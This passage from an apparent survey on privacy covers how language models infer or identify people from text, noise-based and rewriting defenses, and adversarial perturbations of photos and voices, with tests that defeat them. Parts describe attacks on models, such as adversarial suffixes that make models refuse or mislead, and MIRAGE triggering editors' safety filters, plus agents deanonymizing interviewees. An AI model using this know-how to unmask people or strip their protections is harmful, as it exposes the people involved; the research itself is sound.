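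Later work shows how much identification depends on what is already on the web about a person. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews about work from real people's public web pages, removed the names, and asked AI agents with web search to identify the speakers. The best five systems were right 47% to 48% of the time. Among answers given with high confidence, the six strongest systems were right 89% to 97% of the time. But all 822 people had once introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to a page about themselves. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants.

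A service that hides a user's name from a chatbot company can't hide what the user writes. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) compared anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users. With about 30 candidates, it identified 50% to 75% of users in at least one conversation. In a different dataset with 500 to 1,500 candidates, it identified no more than 10%. Both tests allowed false matches for up to 10% of the people who weren't among the candidates.

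### How well people foresee it

Some of a person's writing reveals more than the rest. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) inferred the age and sex of 208 Reddit users from 93,591 real comments, and was right 81% of the time on age and 89% on sex. For each guess, the system listed the comments behind it, typically about 3% of the user's comments. Deleting those made the guesses much worse than deleting the same number at random. So Ruth might be able to lower the manager's 90% by removing a handful of posts, if she knew which ones.

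People often fail to recognize what a language model could infer from a short piece of text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments and asked how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes from them. Each person saw four comments, and each comment gave away exactly one attribute. Participants flagged the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers, since two of the five possible answers counted as flagging it.

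Participants did best with location and relationship status, which they flagged more than 60% of the time. They flagged occupation only 21% of the time, well below chance. For example, one commenter wrote that people had shown them more respect for "driving them around" after a 30th birthday, and a model inferred that the commenter was a taxi driver. Only 8% of participants flagged the right attribute in all four comments, and 14% missed it in all four. People who used chatbots daily did no better than people who rarely did.

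The participants were reading invented comments by strangers, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own words. But they had been told to look for leaks, which people writing forum posts usually don't do. Once they learned what each comment revealed, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% weren't concerned about any. Wang and colleagues then asked them to rewrite the comments to hide the attribute, and a model could still infer it from 72% of the new versions.

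## Adding noise to what a person writes

Ruth could use software to rewrite her posts instead of doing it by hand. Several research groups have built programs that add noise to the words a person writes. If these programs worked well enough, Premise 3 would be easier to defend, because Ruth's posts would leave the same sort of doubt as her survey answers.

Applying full local differential privacy to a whole post at a small ε would make the post useless. A question about painkillers and a question about concert tickets would have to produce any given output with nearly the same probability, so the published text would reveal almost nothing about which question the person wrote. Every usable design therefore protects something smaller than the post, weakens the guarantee or allows a very large ε.

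### Replacing words with similar ones

The most studied designs work on one word at a time. The software represents each word as a point in a many-dimensional space, where words of similar meaning lie close together. It adds random noise to the point and publishes the word nearest the new point. "Oxycodone" might become "codeine" or "aspirin", or stay the same. Other versions score possible replacements by similarity and draw one at random, favoring high scores.

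The guarantee is a looser, distance-based form of LDP. For any two words *x* and *x′* at distance *d*(*x*, *x′*), and any set S of outputs,

Q(S | *x*) ≤ e^(ε × *d*(*x*, *x′*)) × Q(S | *x′*).

Suppose ε is 1. If "oxycodone" and "codeine" are half a unit apart, an output can be at most 1.65 times as probable under one as under the other. If "oxycodone" and "bicycle" are six units apart, the limit is about 403 times. The noise therefore hides which painkiller Ruth wrote about much better than it hides the fact that she wrote about one, which is what her manager mainly cares about.

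The size of a unit depends on how the software arranges words, so the same ε can mean different things in different systems. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) chose low, medium and high values of ε for several methods from the ranges the methods' designers had used. The values were 0.1, 1 and 2 per word for one method and 1, 10 and 20 for another.

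*Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what word noise does to a request for medical advice. In the original, John, a 45-year-old with type 2 diabetes, gets a stomachache after taking metformin. At ε = 8 per word, he becomes James, aged 34, but he still has diabetes and takes metformin. At ε = 0.1, he is "incarcerated" with obesity, takes "harmful penicillin" and suffers from "nutritionalache", so a chatbot could not give John useful advice from the text.

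The strict setting didn't reliably protect people either. In their experiments, up to 72% of the sensitive information leaked at ε = 0.1. They attribute this to the usual practice of giving every word the same privacy budget, whether it names an illness or a meal. Their method labels words by risk, lets the user correct the labels, and adds more noise to riskier words.

### What a whole text costs

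A per-word ε understates the privacy loss for a whole text, because the losses add up over the words. The restaurant reviews that Meisenbacher and colleagues studied average 209 words, so an ε of 1 per word becomes about 208 per review. If each word in one review were one unit from its counterpart in another, the cap on the likelihood ratio between the two reviews would be e^208, or roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros. Keeping the total at 1 would leave about 0.005 per word, and the output would be close to random words.

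*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) was an early critique of the approach. According to *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026), it identified three problems: the theoretical guarantees were weakened, attackers could still identify a text's author, and the content and language were damaged. Later experiments support these criticisms.

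Meisenbacher and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten prolific authors wrote a review. It was right for 95% of untouched reviews, while always guessing the most prolific author would have been right for about 17%. They then applied SanText, a word-replacement method, in a version that changes only the words it rates as most sensitive, based on how common they are. The classifier trained on clean reviews was then right for only 43% to 46%. When the attacker applied the same noise to the training reviews, accuracy rose to between 83% and 86%. Randomized response protects people even if the observer knows exactly how the coins work, but here most of the apparent protection depended on the attacker not knowing the method.

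The software also replaces words separately and one for one, which preserves the text's grammar, context and number of words. If Ruth's question about how long oxycodone stays in the blood becomes "How long does codeine wait in their blood?", most readers can guess what she meant.

A language model can use such clues systematically. Meisenbacher and colleagues gave models three pairs of noised and original texts and asked them to restore other noised texts. With GPT-4o mini at the strictest setting, the reviews' similarity in meaning to their originals rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which rules out very little at an ε of 208.

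The same restoration made the writers harder to identify. The accuracy of the attacker who knew the noise method fell from 83% to 69%, presumably because the model replaced each writer's style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that people run a model over their noised text before publishing it. But the result varies by model. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash restored the texts, the accuracy of the attacker who had trained on clean reviews rose from 43% to 58%. Running a model over Ruth's noised posts might help hide which pseudonymous account is hers, but it would also make the posts easier to understand.

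### Scrambling the letters

Batan Arachchige and colleagues add noise to individual characters by applying the multiple-choice version of randomized response to a set of 94 printable characters. At ε = 5.5, each character has about a 72% chance of staying the same, and otherwise the software replaces it with one of the other 93 at random. The user sends the garbled prompt to a chatbot, which repairs what it can and then does the task.

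Ideally, a chatbot can repair common words but not rare ones, such as surnames and phone numbers. In tests on medical records, GPT-4o mini restored 70% of ordinary words at ε = 5.5 but only 18% of sensitive ones, which is close to the share whose letters would all survive the noise by chance. Asking the model to try again hardly improved its results on the sensitive words. At ε = 8, it restored 95% of ordinary words and 85% of sensitive ones. At ε = 4, it restored almost nothing of either kind.

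The guarantee covers a single character, so at ε = 5.5 per character, the total ε is 33 for a six-letter word and 5,500 for a post of 1,000 characters. The protection comes mostly from the rarity of the words. Letters in a common word depend on each other and on the sentence, like the ten nurses on one ward who share a supply of pills, so an observer can pool the evidence. Batan Arachchige and colleagues want common words to be recoverable, because they count only details such as names, addresses and record numbers as sensitive, and they say they don't claim to cover every case. They don't cover Ruth's case, because she gave herself away with ordinary words like "painkiller", "sleep" and "watch", which a model would restore first.

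### Randomizing a whole rewrite

Another approach has a language model paraphrase the document and adds the randomness to the model's choice of words. A method called DP-Prompt limits how strongly the model may prefer one candidate for the next word over another. Its guarantee covers the whole document, which is what Ruth would want, but the cost grows with every word written. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, give it as

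ε = 2*nw*/*T*,

where *n* is the number of tokens in the paraphrase, *w* is the width of the range that the model's scores may span, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are. A readable setting has *w* = 50 and *T* = 0.75. For 900 tokens, ε is then 120,000. Narrowing the range to 5 and raising the temperature to 1.75 still leaves ε above 5,000, and at that width the text was already garbled.

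Thareja and colleagues tested how well such paraphrases hide details in European Court of Human Rights cases. The attacker knew the rest of the document and had to choose the right name, date or code from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The best attack succeeded 63% of the time against an ordinary paraphrase and 57% against the readable version of DP-Prompt.

Their own method, DP-Fusion, runs the model on the document twice, with and without the sensitive details, and blends the two sets of word probabilities. The blend can differ only by a limited amount from the probabilities without the details. The attacks succeeded at most 29% of the time and the text stayed fluent, but deleting the details before paraphrasing also limited the attacks to 29% and kept the text nearly as fluent. DP-Fusion's formal guarantee is weak, with ε between 16 and 66, and covers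 only the words that a person or a program has marked as sensitive. Programs that mark names and dates miss about 4% of them, and wouldn't be expected to mark a joke about sleeping for three hours.

### Hiding a question among decoys

When Ruth writes to a chatbot instead of a forum, she can hide her question among other questions. The chatbot answers all of them, and her device discards the answers she doesn't need.

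In *Ask in the Crowd*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split each question into an opening and an ending. The device adds noise to the opening, and a small model on the device writes several alternative endings for it. The device then adds noise to every ending, shuffles the candidates and sends them all. Plausible endings hid the real one better in a test on film reviews, which tried to identify the real candidate by how natural each one looked. It succeeded 98% of the time when the decoys were random words, and 14% when they were endings written to fit.

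With nine decoys, the language model GPT-4o mini picked the real question 23% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. With 29 decoys, it did so 10% of the time, compared with 3%. It recovered about half of the question's words regardless of the number of decoys, mostly from the opening that all the candidates share.

Decoys reduce accuracy far less than replacing words does. On real questions put to a chatbot, the model answered 72.6% correctly both with decoys and without protection. Three word-replacing methods reduced this to between 37% and 44%.

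The guarantee is again distance-based, and it compares pairs of questions that differ in either the opening or the ending. It also covers only one question at a time. Over several weeks, Ruth's real questions would keep coming back to the same subject, while freshly drawn decoys probably wouldn't, so a provider who kept her history could identify the real ones by looking for recurring subjects.

*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) spreads the cost of decoys over many users. In a request for career advice for someone working in cybersecurity, only "cybersecurity" is sensitive. The user encrypts that word so that an intermediary can't read it. The intermediary groups requests that share the same general instruction, adds versions with other professions, and sends the shuffled batch to the chatbot. This cut the cost of decoys by a factor of up to about five, but the privacy guarantee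 covers only the details that a user marks as private. The basic design also assumes that the intermediary and the chatbot's provider don't share information with each other. The method would do little for Ruth if she asked how long a certain drug stays in the blood, since the general instruction is revealing whichever drug she names.

None of this helps with forum posts. Other nurses can't read ten versions of each post and ignore nine.

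### Rewriting until a model guesses wrong

Instead of adding calculated noise, one can have a language model remove the clues that reveal personal attributes. Staab and colleagues had already shown how much models can infer from text, and in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) they used the same ability to protect writers. One model guesses an attribute from the text and explains which clues it used. Another rewrites the text to remove them, and the cycle repeats.

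Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, refine this by also giving the rewriting model the guesser's step-by-step reasoning and a list of the words that most influenced the guess. The table shows how often two strong models inferred the right attribute before and after each method, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting. Both sets of texts are synthetic.

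| Texts | Inferring model | Original text | Staab and colleagues' method | Yan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short comments | GPT-4o | 71% | 26% | 27% |
| Short comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 26% | 24% |
| Invented user profiles | GPT-4o | 71% | 42% | 34% |
| Invented user profiles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 44% | 35% |

Rewriting helped more for some attributes than for others. When a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, did the guessing, Yan and colleagues' rewriting cut its accuracy from 74% to 7% for location, from 79% to 53% for gender and from 51% to 41% for income. If about half of the writers are women, a guess about gender that is right 53% of the time is barely better than chance, and Ruth's coins are meant to leave an observer with that kind of guess. Yan and colleagues nevertheless regard the gender result as a weakness of rewriting in general, because the attacker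 still gets a guess for every text. The income result is a better example of that weakness.

Their other defense leaves the text alone and adds a string of characters at the end, found by trial and error, that makes the model refuse to guess. On Llama 2 7B, it cut accuracy from 54% to 2%, or to about 14% if the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses. The string also carried over to some other open models. Finding one requires access to the model's word probabilities, so they could not optimize one for GPT-4o or Gemini. The revealing sentences remain in full, so an attacker could also delete the string or read the post themselves.

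None of these methods has an ε. The accuracy figures come from particular models and texts, and a better model may find clues that those models missed. The method in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* and its successors may still protect people better in practice than word noise with a formal guarantee, since an ε of 208 doesn't limit future attackers much either.

Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, reject noise partly because it can make a text unusable. Random changes to the names in a piece of computer code, for instance, can stop it from running. They instead use a model that follows a written rulebook based on European data protection law and replaces details with more general ones, so that "Project Titan" becomes a strategic internal initiative. Their standard, which they call plausible deniability, is that at least five real people, firms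 or projects fit the rewritten text. This resembles the test for synthetic records, except that the model estimates the number, because nobody can list everyone in the world who fits a description.

The system neutralized 90% of the risks to trade secrets, compared with under 5% for tools that look for patterns such as names and card numbers. It failed on technical questions that depend on an exact detail, such as a company's own error code, because hiding the detail makes the question unanswerable.

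### Leaving doubt or planting a false belief

Grötzner and Tippe's system may also replace a real project with a plausible fiction, which they count as extra protection because it misleads an intruder. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, in *Sanitization or Deception?*, argue that misleading someone is different from protecting privacy, and that a drop in an observer's accuracy doesn't show which has happened. The observer may guess wrong because the text leaves the matter open or because it points convincingly to something false.

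One example is someone who posts about the arrival of a first baby, which suggests an age between 25 and 30. Software can hide the writer's true age by dropping the word "first" and referring more generally to family news. The writer could then plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 40, so an observer becomes less sure. Software can also hide it by saying that the child arrived during the writer's mid-term exams, which leads an observer to conclude confidently that the writer is about 21.

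To measure the difference, Paudel and colleagues recorded how often an inferring model was right and how confident it said it was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some topics suggest an answer by themselves, as when a model assumes that people discussing sports are men. They therefore first asked the model for its confidence given only the topic, and used that as a baseline. For each topic *t*, the two scores are

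log₂(accuracy / baseline confidence) and log₂(confidence / baseline confidence),

which they averaged over topics. A score of 0 means that the text added nothing to the topic, and a score of 1 means that the figure doubled. Privacy in their sense requires both scores to fall. If accuracy falls and confidence stays high, they call the result deception.

The texts were synthetic Reddit-style conversations labeled with income, gender, age and relationship status. Three models rewrote them under two instructions. One was to make details more general without inventing anything, and the other was to plant subtle hints at a different value. Llama 3.3 70B then tried to infer the true values. The table gives the results for gender when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, with the scores converted back into multiples of the baseline.

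| Text | Accuracy relative to baseline | Confidence relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Rewritten to be more general | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten to mislead | 0.31 | 1.14 |

The misleading rewrite reduced the inferring model's accuracy much more than the general one did, but the model was nearly as confident in its mostly wrong guesses as it had been in its mostly right ones. The more general rewrite gave it hardly any information beyond the topic. Results were broadly similar for the other attributes and for Llama's own rewrites. A smaller DeepSeek model changed the texts less when told to mislead, and the inferring model's confidence fell somewhat.

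Paudel and colleagues also say that deception often raised confidence, but they tested whether confidence had fallen, and failing to detect a fall is not evidence of a rise. In most cases confidence stayed close to its original level, which is enough to support their distinction. The model also reported its own confidence scores, which may be poorly calibrated, and the conversations were invented. The results are reassuring in that models told to generalize mostly did so. The single-prompt method also performed about as well as Staab and colleagues' repeated cycle while using a fifth of the computation.

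Only the version that leaves doubt gives a person formal deniability like that of randomized response. Ruth's coins protect her even though her manager knows the procedure, and he can correctly judge how uncertain to be. The misleading rewrite works only while the manager doesn't know about it. In the table, the guess about gender was right less than a third of the time in a typical topic. Since the data had only two labels for gender, an observer who knew what the software was doing could reverse the guess and be right more than two thirds of the time. Similarly, when Warner's spinner is set to *p* = 0, everybody gives the false answer, and the replies are exactly as revealing as at *p* = 1.

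One of Yan and colleagues' methods has this weakness. When a model kept guessing despite a string meant to make it refuse, they searched for another string that would steer it to a particular wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This cut accuracy from 58% to 10%, but an attacker who knew that the software always swapped male and female could swap them back. The attacker would gain much less when there are many possible values, as with age, because knowing that the answer is false rules out only one of them.

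Randomized response also produces false answers, but they don't deceive the researcher, because she knows how common they are. However, scrambled text can mislead a reader who doesn't know it was altered. Someone who knows that software scrambled John's medical question will ignore the word "incarcerated", but a colleague who doesn't know this might believe that John has been in prison.

The software may harm the person it is supposed to protect. Paudel and colleagues mention advertising, job screening, and health or financial services chosen for the wrong age group. If software turned Ruth's complaint about sleeping for three hours into a hint that she had a newborn, her manager might stop suspecting drugs but pass her over for promotion because he expected her to take leave. If it changed the drug in a question she asked, a nurse who replied might give her dangerous advice. Invented details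 might also happen to fit another nurse on the ward, who would then be suspected of writing Ruth's posts.

Planting a false belief can still be the right choice for some people. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may be safer if he is wrongly convinced that she lives in another city than if he is unsure and keeps looking. But her safety then depends on his believing the text and never learning that software chose the city.

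## Altering photographs and voice recordings

A colleague who wants to fabricate a video of Ruth taking drugs needs a picture of her face and perhaps a recording of her voice, but not her forum posts. Researchers have built tools that add noise to photographs and voice recordings before people post them.

Some methods add random noise, as Ruth's coins do, which limits how much the altered picture can reveal about her. The best-known tools instead add a different kind of noise called an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make an AI model misread the picture. People hardly notice the change, so Ruth can still use the photo, but it doesn't limit what an observer can learn from the photo.

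### Random noise in a picture of a face

Pixelization divides a face into squares and fills each square with its average shade. Pixelization alone is not random, so anyone with photos of all the nurses could pixelize each photo and look for the closest match.

*Sanitization of Multimedia Content* (2022) describes a 2018 method that adds random noise to the shade of each square of a pixelated photograph. In its example, the squares are 16 pixels wide and ε is 0.5. *Privacy Blur* (2025) explains that larger squares add protection by keeping less detail, and stronger noise does so by making the remaining detail less reliable.

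An ε of 0.5 gives weaker protection here than it suggests, because it covers a change of only 16 pixels. Shades run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each square is the average of 256 pixels, so changing 16 pixels moves the averages by at most about 16 shades in total. Dividing 16 by 0.5 gives typical noise of about 32 shades per square.

Ruth's face might fill 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 in all. Hiding the whole face at the same ε would require noise 1,024 times stronger, or about 32,600 shades on a scale that ends at 255, and nothing of the picture would survive. With the weaker noise, the ε for the whole face is 512.

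*Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation* (2021) also objects that pixel-level guarantees protect pixels rather than the people in the picture. It instead uses a generative model that represents each face as a list of numbers. The software limits the range of these numbers, adds random noise, and uses the model to turn the result into a realistic face that differs from the original. In one example, it replaces a bystander in the background and leaves the main subject unchanged. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) also adds noise inside a generative model. In its experiments, the new faces kept useful features about as well as those produced by an older family of methods that hide each person among several others.

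By the post-processing rule, no present or future AI system can learn more about the original face from such a picture than ε allows. The same limit applies to Ruth's friends. Suppose a friend recognizes Ruth in 99% of her photos and mistakes only one stranger in a million for her. By the error-rate limits that apply to an accuser, e^ε must then be at least 990,000, so ε must be at least 13.8. No method with a small ε can leave a face that friends recognize this well. Random noise is therefore suitable for bystanders or patients in research footage, but not for a profile picture.

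### Changes computed to mislead a model

Face recognition software converts each photo into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and photos of the same person get similar lists. To identify someone filmed by a street camera, the software finds the stored photo with the most similar list.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a tool that exploits this. It takes Ruth's photo *x* and a photo *x*_T of someone who looks very different. Then it searches for a small change δ that minimizes

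Dist(Φ(*x*_T), Φ(*x* + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ,

where Φ is the software that produces the feature vectors, Dist is the distance between two of them, and ρ limits the visible change. To a person, the result still looks like Ruth. To the software, it resembles the other person. A company that collects Ruth's altered photos therefore learns the wrong features for her, and it should fail to match her with an unaltered picture from a street camera.

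The effect of altering a photograph depends on which pixels change and in which direction. For voice recordings, Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) compared the changes computed by their tool, *AntiFake*, with random noise of the same distribution and found that the random noise protected less well.

These tools provide no ε guarantee, because the altered photo still contains everything a person needs to recognize Ruth. They work only if the software processes faces the way their designers expected.

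### What the developers reported

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, regardless of how the tracker trained its model. When half of the tracker's photos of a user were unaltered, Fawkes still worked more than 80% of the time with the help of photos posted under an invented second identity. It succeeded every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

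In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) got very different results for Fawkes. They point out that the commercial tests in the Fawkes paper used a collection of only 50 photos, and that police often review a list of likely matches instead of a single name. Their own tool, LowKey, computes its changes against four recognition models at once to improve the chances of fooling an unknown one. They protected the stored photos of 100 celebrities and asked the Amazon and Microsoft services to identify new photos of them. The Amazon test also included a large collection of photos of strangers.

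| Test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: best match correct | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon: correct name among 50 best matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft: best match correct | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Later tools target fabrication. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which alters a photo so that an image generator produces unrealistic edits of it. The paper reports that this works on large image generators. It also describes eliminating malicious editing altogether as "in some sense, impossible" and aims only to make it harder.

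Some artists worry that customers will turn to AI imitations of their work. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that alters an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns a recognizably different style. In its original evaluation, imitation succeeded for 6% of protected pictures and 96% of unprotected ones.

AntiFake does the same for voices, changing a recording so that it still sounds right to people but not to speech software. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where its developers worked, AntiFake protected voices more than 95% of the time against five speech synthesizers.

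### A posted photo cannot be updated

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and LowKey against trackers who adapt to them. A standard recognition model misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. A model adapted to the tools misidentified protected users no more often than anyone else. Trackers can study the tools because they are public, but users can't see a tracker's model or find out whether their protection works.

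A tracker who has never heard of these tools can defeat them by waiting for newer recognition models. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and its developers released a stronger version in April 2021. That version failed against MagFace, a recognition model from March 2021 whose designers had not built it to resist Fawkes. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a recognition model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey.

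Updating Fawkes doesn't protect photos that are already online. One recognition model always misidentified users who had protected all their photos with the new version, but it was wrong only 6% of the time when half of a user's photos had the old protection and half had the new.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the comparison with an arms race, in which each side can respond to the other's moves. A user has to choose a protection before posting a photo, but a tracker who has copied it can try every model invented later. Faces change slowly enough that photos of a 20-year-old can identify the same person at 30. So the protection must defeat every model of the next decade, because a tracker needs only one that works. Ruth can't take back a survey answer either, but the cap on what it reveals doesn't weaken as models improve.

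Shan and colleagues did not present their tool, Fawkes, as future-proof, and Cherepanova and colleagues accept that a specially built system might get around their tool, LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested curated celebrity photos with one protected user at a time, which may have made the tracker's job easier. But they also assumed that users had protected all their photos, which few people manage.

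The researchers also worry that the tools can leave people worse off. Someone who would never have posted photos may do so because the software seems to make it safe. The altered photos may also attract attention, since a detector they trained identified them with 99.8% precision and recall.

### Tests on artists' pictures

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) evaluated Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They took 18 protected works by each of ten artists, trained an image model on them and had it draw ten new subjects in each artist's style. Paid online workers compared the results with imitations from a model trained on the unprotected originals. If the workers chose each kind half the time, the protection had no effect.

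Even when the researchers made no attempt to get around Glaze, the workers preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time, compared with the 10% at most implied by Glaze's original evaluation. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the software that trained the model. They then tried four simple ways of getting around the tools. With the best one, the median artist's rate was above 40% for all three tools. This method worked about as well on living artists as on famous historical ones, and it used only software that already existed when the tools came out.

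The workers were not artists, and Hönig and colleagues found few artists willing to take part. The researchers argue that lay people's judgment still matters to an artist's income because lay people are the potential customers. Protection also varied widely from artist to artist, and artists have no way to check how well they are protected.

After the researchers disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. As with Fawkes, the update helps only with pictures that artists post from then on.

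*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that recognizes altered artwork and removes the alterations. The University of Cambridge reports that the software detected pictures protected by NightShade, a tool related to Glaze that corrupts models trained on those pictures, with 99.98% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how completely the software restores a picture or how well it works against Glaze. People have downloaded Glaze and NightShade more than 8.8 million times, according to LightShed's website.

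### Tests on voices

In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 25 speakers with six programs and played the clones to two systems that verify a speaker's identity, like those some banks use. They counted only sentences for which a clone of the unprotected voice had fooled at least one system. Clones of recordings protected by AntiFake passed 15% of the time on one system and 16% on the other. After the researchers removed much of the protection with their own software, the clones passed 66% and 76% of the time. Twenty listeners also thought these clones sounded more like the real speakers than clones of the protected recordings did.

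Two other voice tools did no better. Fan and colleagues also let one of them account for their removal method when computing its changes, but the clones still passed more than 80% of the time.

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that voice protections can work. It tested newer protections against 18 recent open cloning models, and the strongest ones made most of the clones noticeably worse. An ordinary noise remover didn't undo this effect, probably because, unlike Fan and colleagues' software, it wasn't designed to. A protected recording may therefore stop a casual prankster with a free cloning program, but not a fraudster who is willing to look for better software.

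### Tests on current image editors

The most widely used image editors now belong to companies that keep their models secret, so a protection tool can't compute its changes to a photo directly against those models. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard and two later tools designed to be more robust or more transferable. All three were ineffective against the editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI in June 2026. Nasery and colleagues note that PhotoGuard still works well against open editors, whose models anyone can inspect.

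MIRAGE targets the safety filter that the companies run before editing a picture. It alters a photo so that the filter mistakes it for forbidden content, such as sexual images, and the service refuses to edit it whatever the user asks for. In tests on 148 pictures, each of the three services refused more than 88% of the time. Ordinary image processing never brought the refusal rate below 72%. When an adversary used AI models to undo the alterations, Google's and xAI's editors refused only 12.5% of the time, but this also damaged the pictures. An AI judge found that some of the edited pictures no longer looked like the same person.

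MIRAGE depends on filters that the companies can change without notice. It would also stop Ruth from using these services on her own photo, and other websites with similar filters might mistake the photo for a sexual image and block it.

Protection can weaken even when no one tries to remove it. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) compressed and resized protected portraits, as commonly happens when people share photos. They compared fakes made from these portraits with fakes made from unprotected ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

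Compression and resizing raised the similarity from 0.47 to 0.70 for Silencer, a tool against fake videos of a person talking. They raised it from 0.51 to 0.88 for DF-RAP, even though it was designed to account for compression by social networks. FaceLock, which protects against photo editing, kept most of its effect, with the similarity rising from 0.52 to 0.60.

Developers keep publishing stronger tools. *NullEdit* (2026) tests an existing protection, DeContext, on the open editor Step1X-Edit. DeContext cut the measured similarity between the person in the photo and the face in the edited picture from 0.46 to 0.14. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) reports protection that works about as well after compression, blurring and random noise. An adversary who studies the tool would be a harder test. *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (2026) assumes that the defender can inspect the part of the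 editor that reads pictures, or has a similar model. That may not be true for a commercial service.

Nasery and colleagues, like PhotoGuard's designers, defend such tools as a way of making abuse harder. The tools are a fair defense against people who act on impulse, such as a student who wants a fake picture of a classmate and may give up when the first app refuses. They are weak against a stalker or an organized fraudster, who has a reason to keep trying and can save the photo until a better editor comes out.

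### One photograph is enough

Early face-swapping software needed many pictures, but current editors can start from a single photo and a written instruction, which weakens the case for protecting individual pictures. Sun and colleagues describe programs that turn one portrait and a sound recording into a video of the person speaking.

A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice. Jin and colleagues found that clones improved quickly as the sample grew to about 8 to 12 seconds, then slowly. Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice* points out that anyone who sends even occasional voice messages has already supplied enough material.

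Forgers need so little material because the model has already learned from many other people how faces turn, age and reflect light. Ruth's photo only has to show how her face differs from theirs. Language models can infer a stranger's age or home town from a few comments for much the same reason.

Ruth would therefore have to protect every usable picture of herself. If she alters 99 photos and leaves one alone, a forger can use that one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that even face recognition, which can draw on a whole collection of photos, works much better once it has a single unaltered one. *BlurGuard* (2025), which introduced one of the tools that failed in Nasery and colleagues' test, acknowledges that protection is useless once an unprotected copy is public.

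Many of these pictures are outside her control. Shan and colleagues note that friends, family, the media, employers and government websites may post them. Ruth's colleague could take her picture from the hospital's staff page or photograph her himself at a party. Adding random noise with a small ε to one picture would not help either, because it limits only what that picture reveals. The researcher learns about Ruth's drug use only from Ruth, who can flip her coins before she answers, but anyone who meets her can photograph her face.

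*BlurGuard* suggests putting safeguards in the editing services, for example by blocking users whose identity the service hasn't verified. That would protect Ruth no matter who took the photo, but it would not stop someone who runs an open model on his own computer.

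## Do people trust randomized answers to protect them?

Suppose Ruth's manager has only her survey answer, with no photos, forum posts or language model. Premise 4 still requires him to respect the doubt that the coins create, and Ruth has to guess whether he will before she answers. Nobody sees her coins, so if she expects him to treat every yes as a confession, she can ignore them and say no.

Refusals like this can weaken the protection for everyone else. In the two-coin survey, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 3 because 75% of users and 25% of non-users say yes. If half of the non-users refused to say yes when the coin told them to, only 12.5% of non-users would say yes, and the ratio would rise to 6. A manager who initially thought a nurse had a 10% chance of using drugs would then raise that to 40% after a yes, instead of 25%. If half of the users also said no whatever the coins showed,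 the ratio would fall back to 3, but the researcher would badly underestimate drug use.

### How researchers detect false answers

Researchers usually test randomized response by asking some people a question directly and others with a chance device. They assume people hide embarrassing facts rather than invent them, so they treat the higher estimate as more honest. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, explain that this is risky because a method can raise the estimate either by reducing false negatives (guilty people who deny it) or by adding false positives (innocent people whom the method counts as guilty). The estimate alone doesn't show which happened.

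Telling them apart requires records of what each person really did, which researchers rarely have. It is easier to ask about something that almost nobody has done, because any estimate well above zero must then come from false positives.

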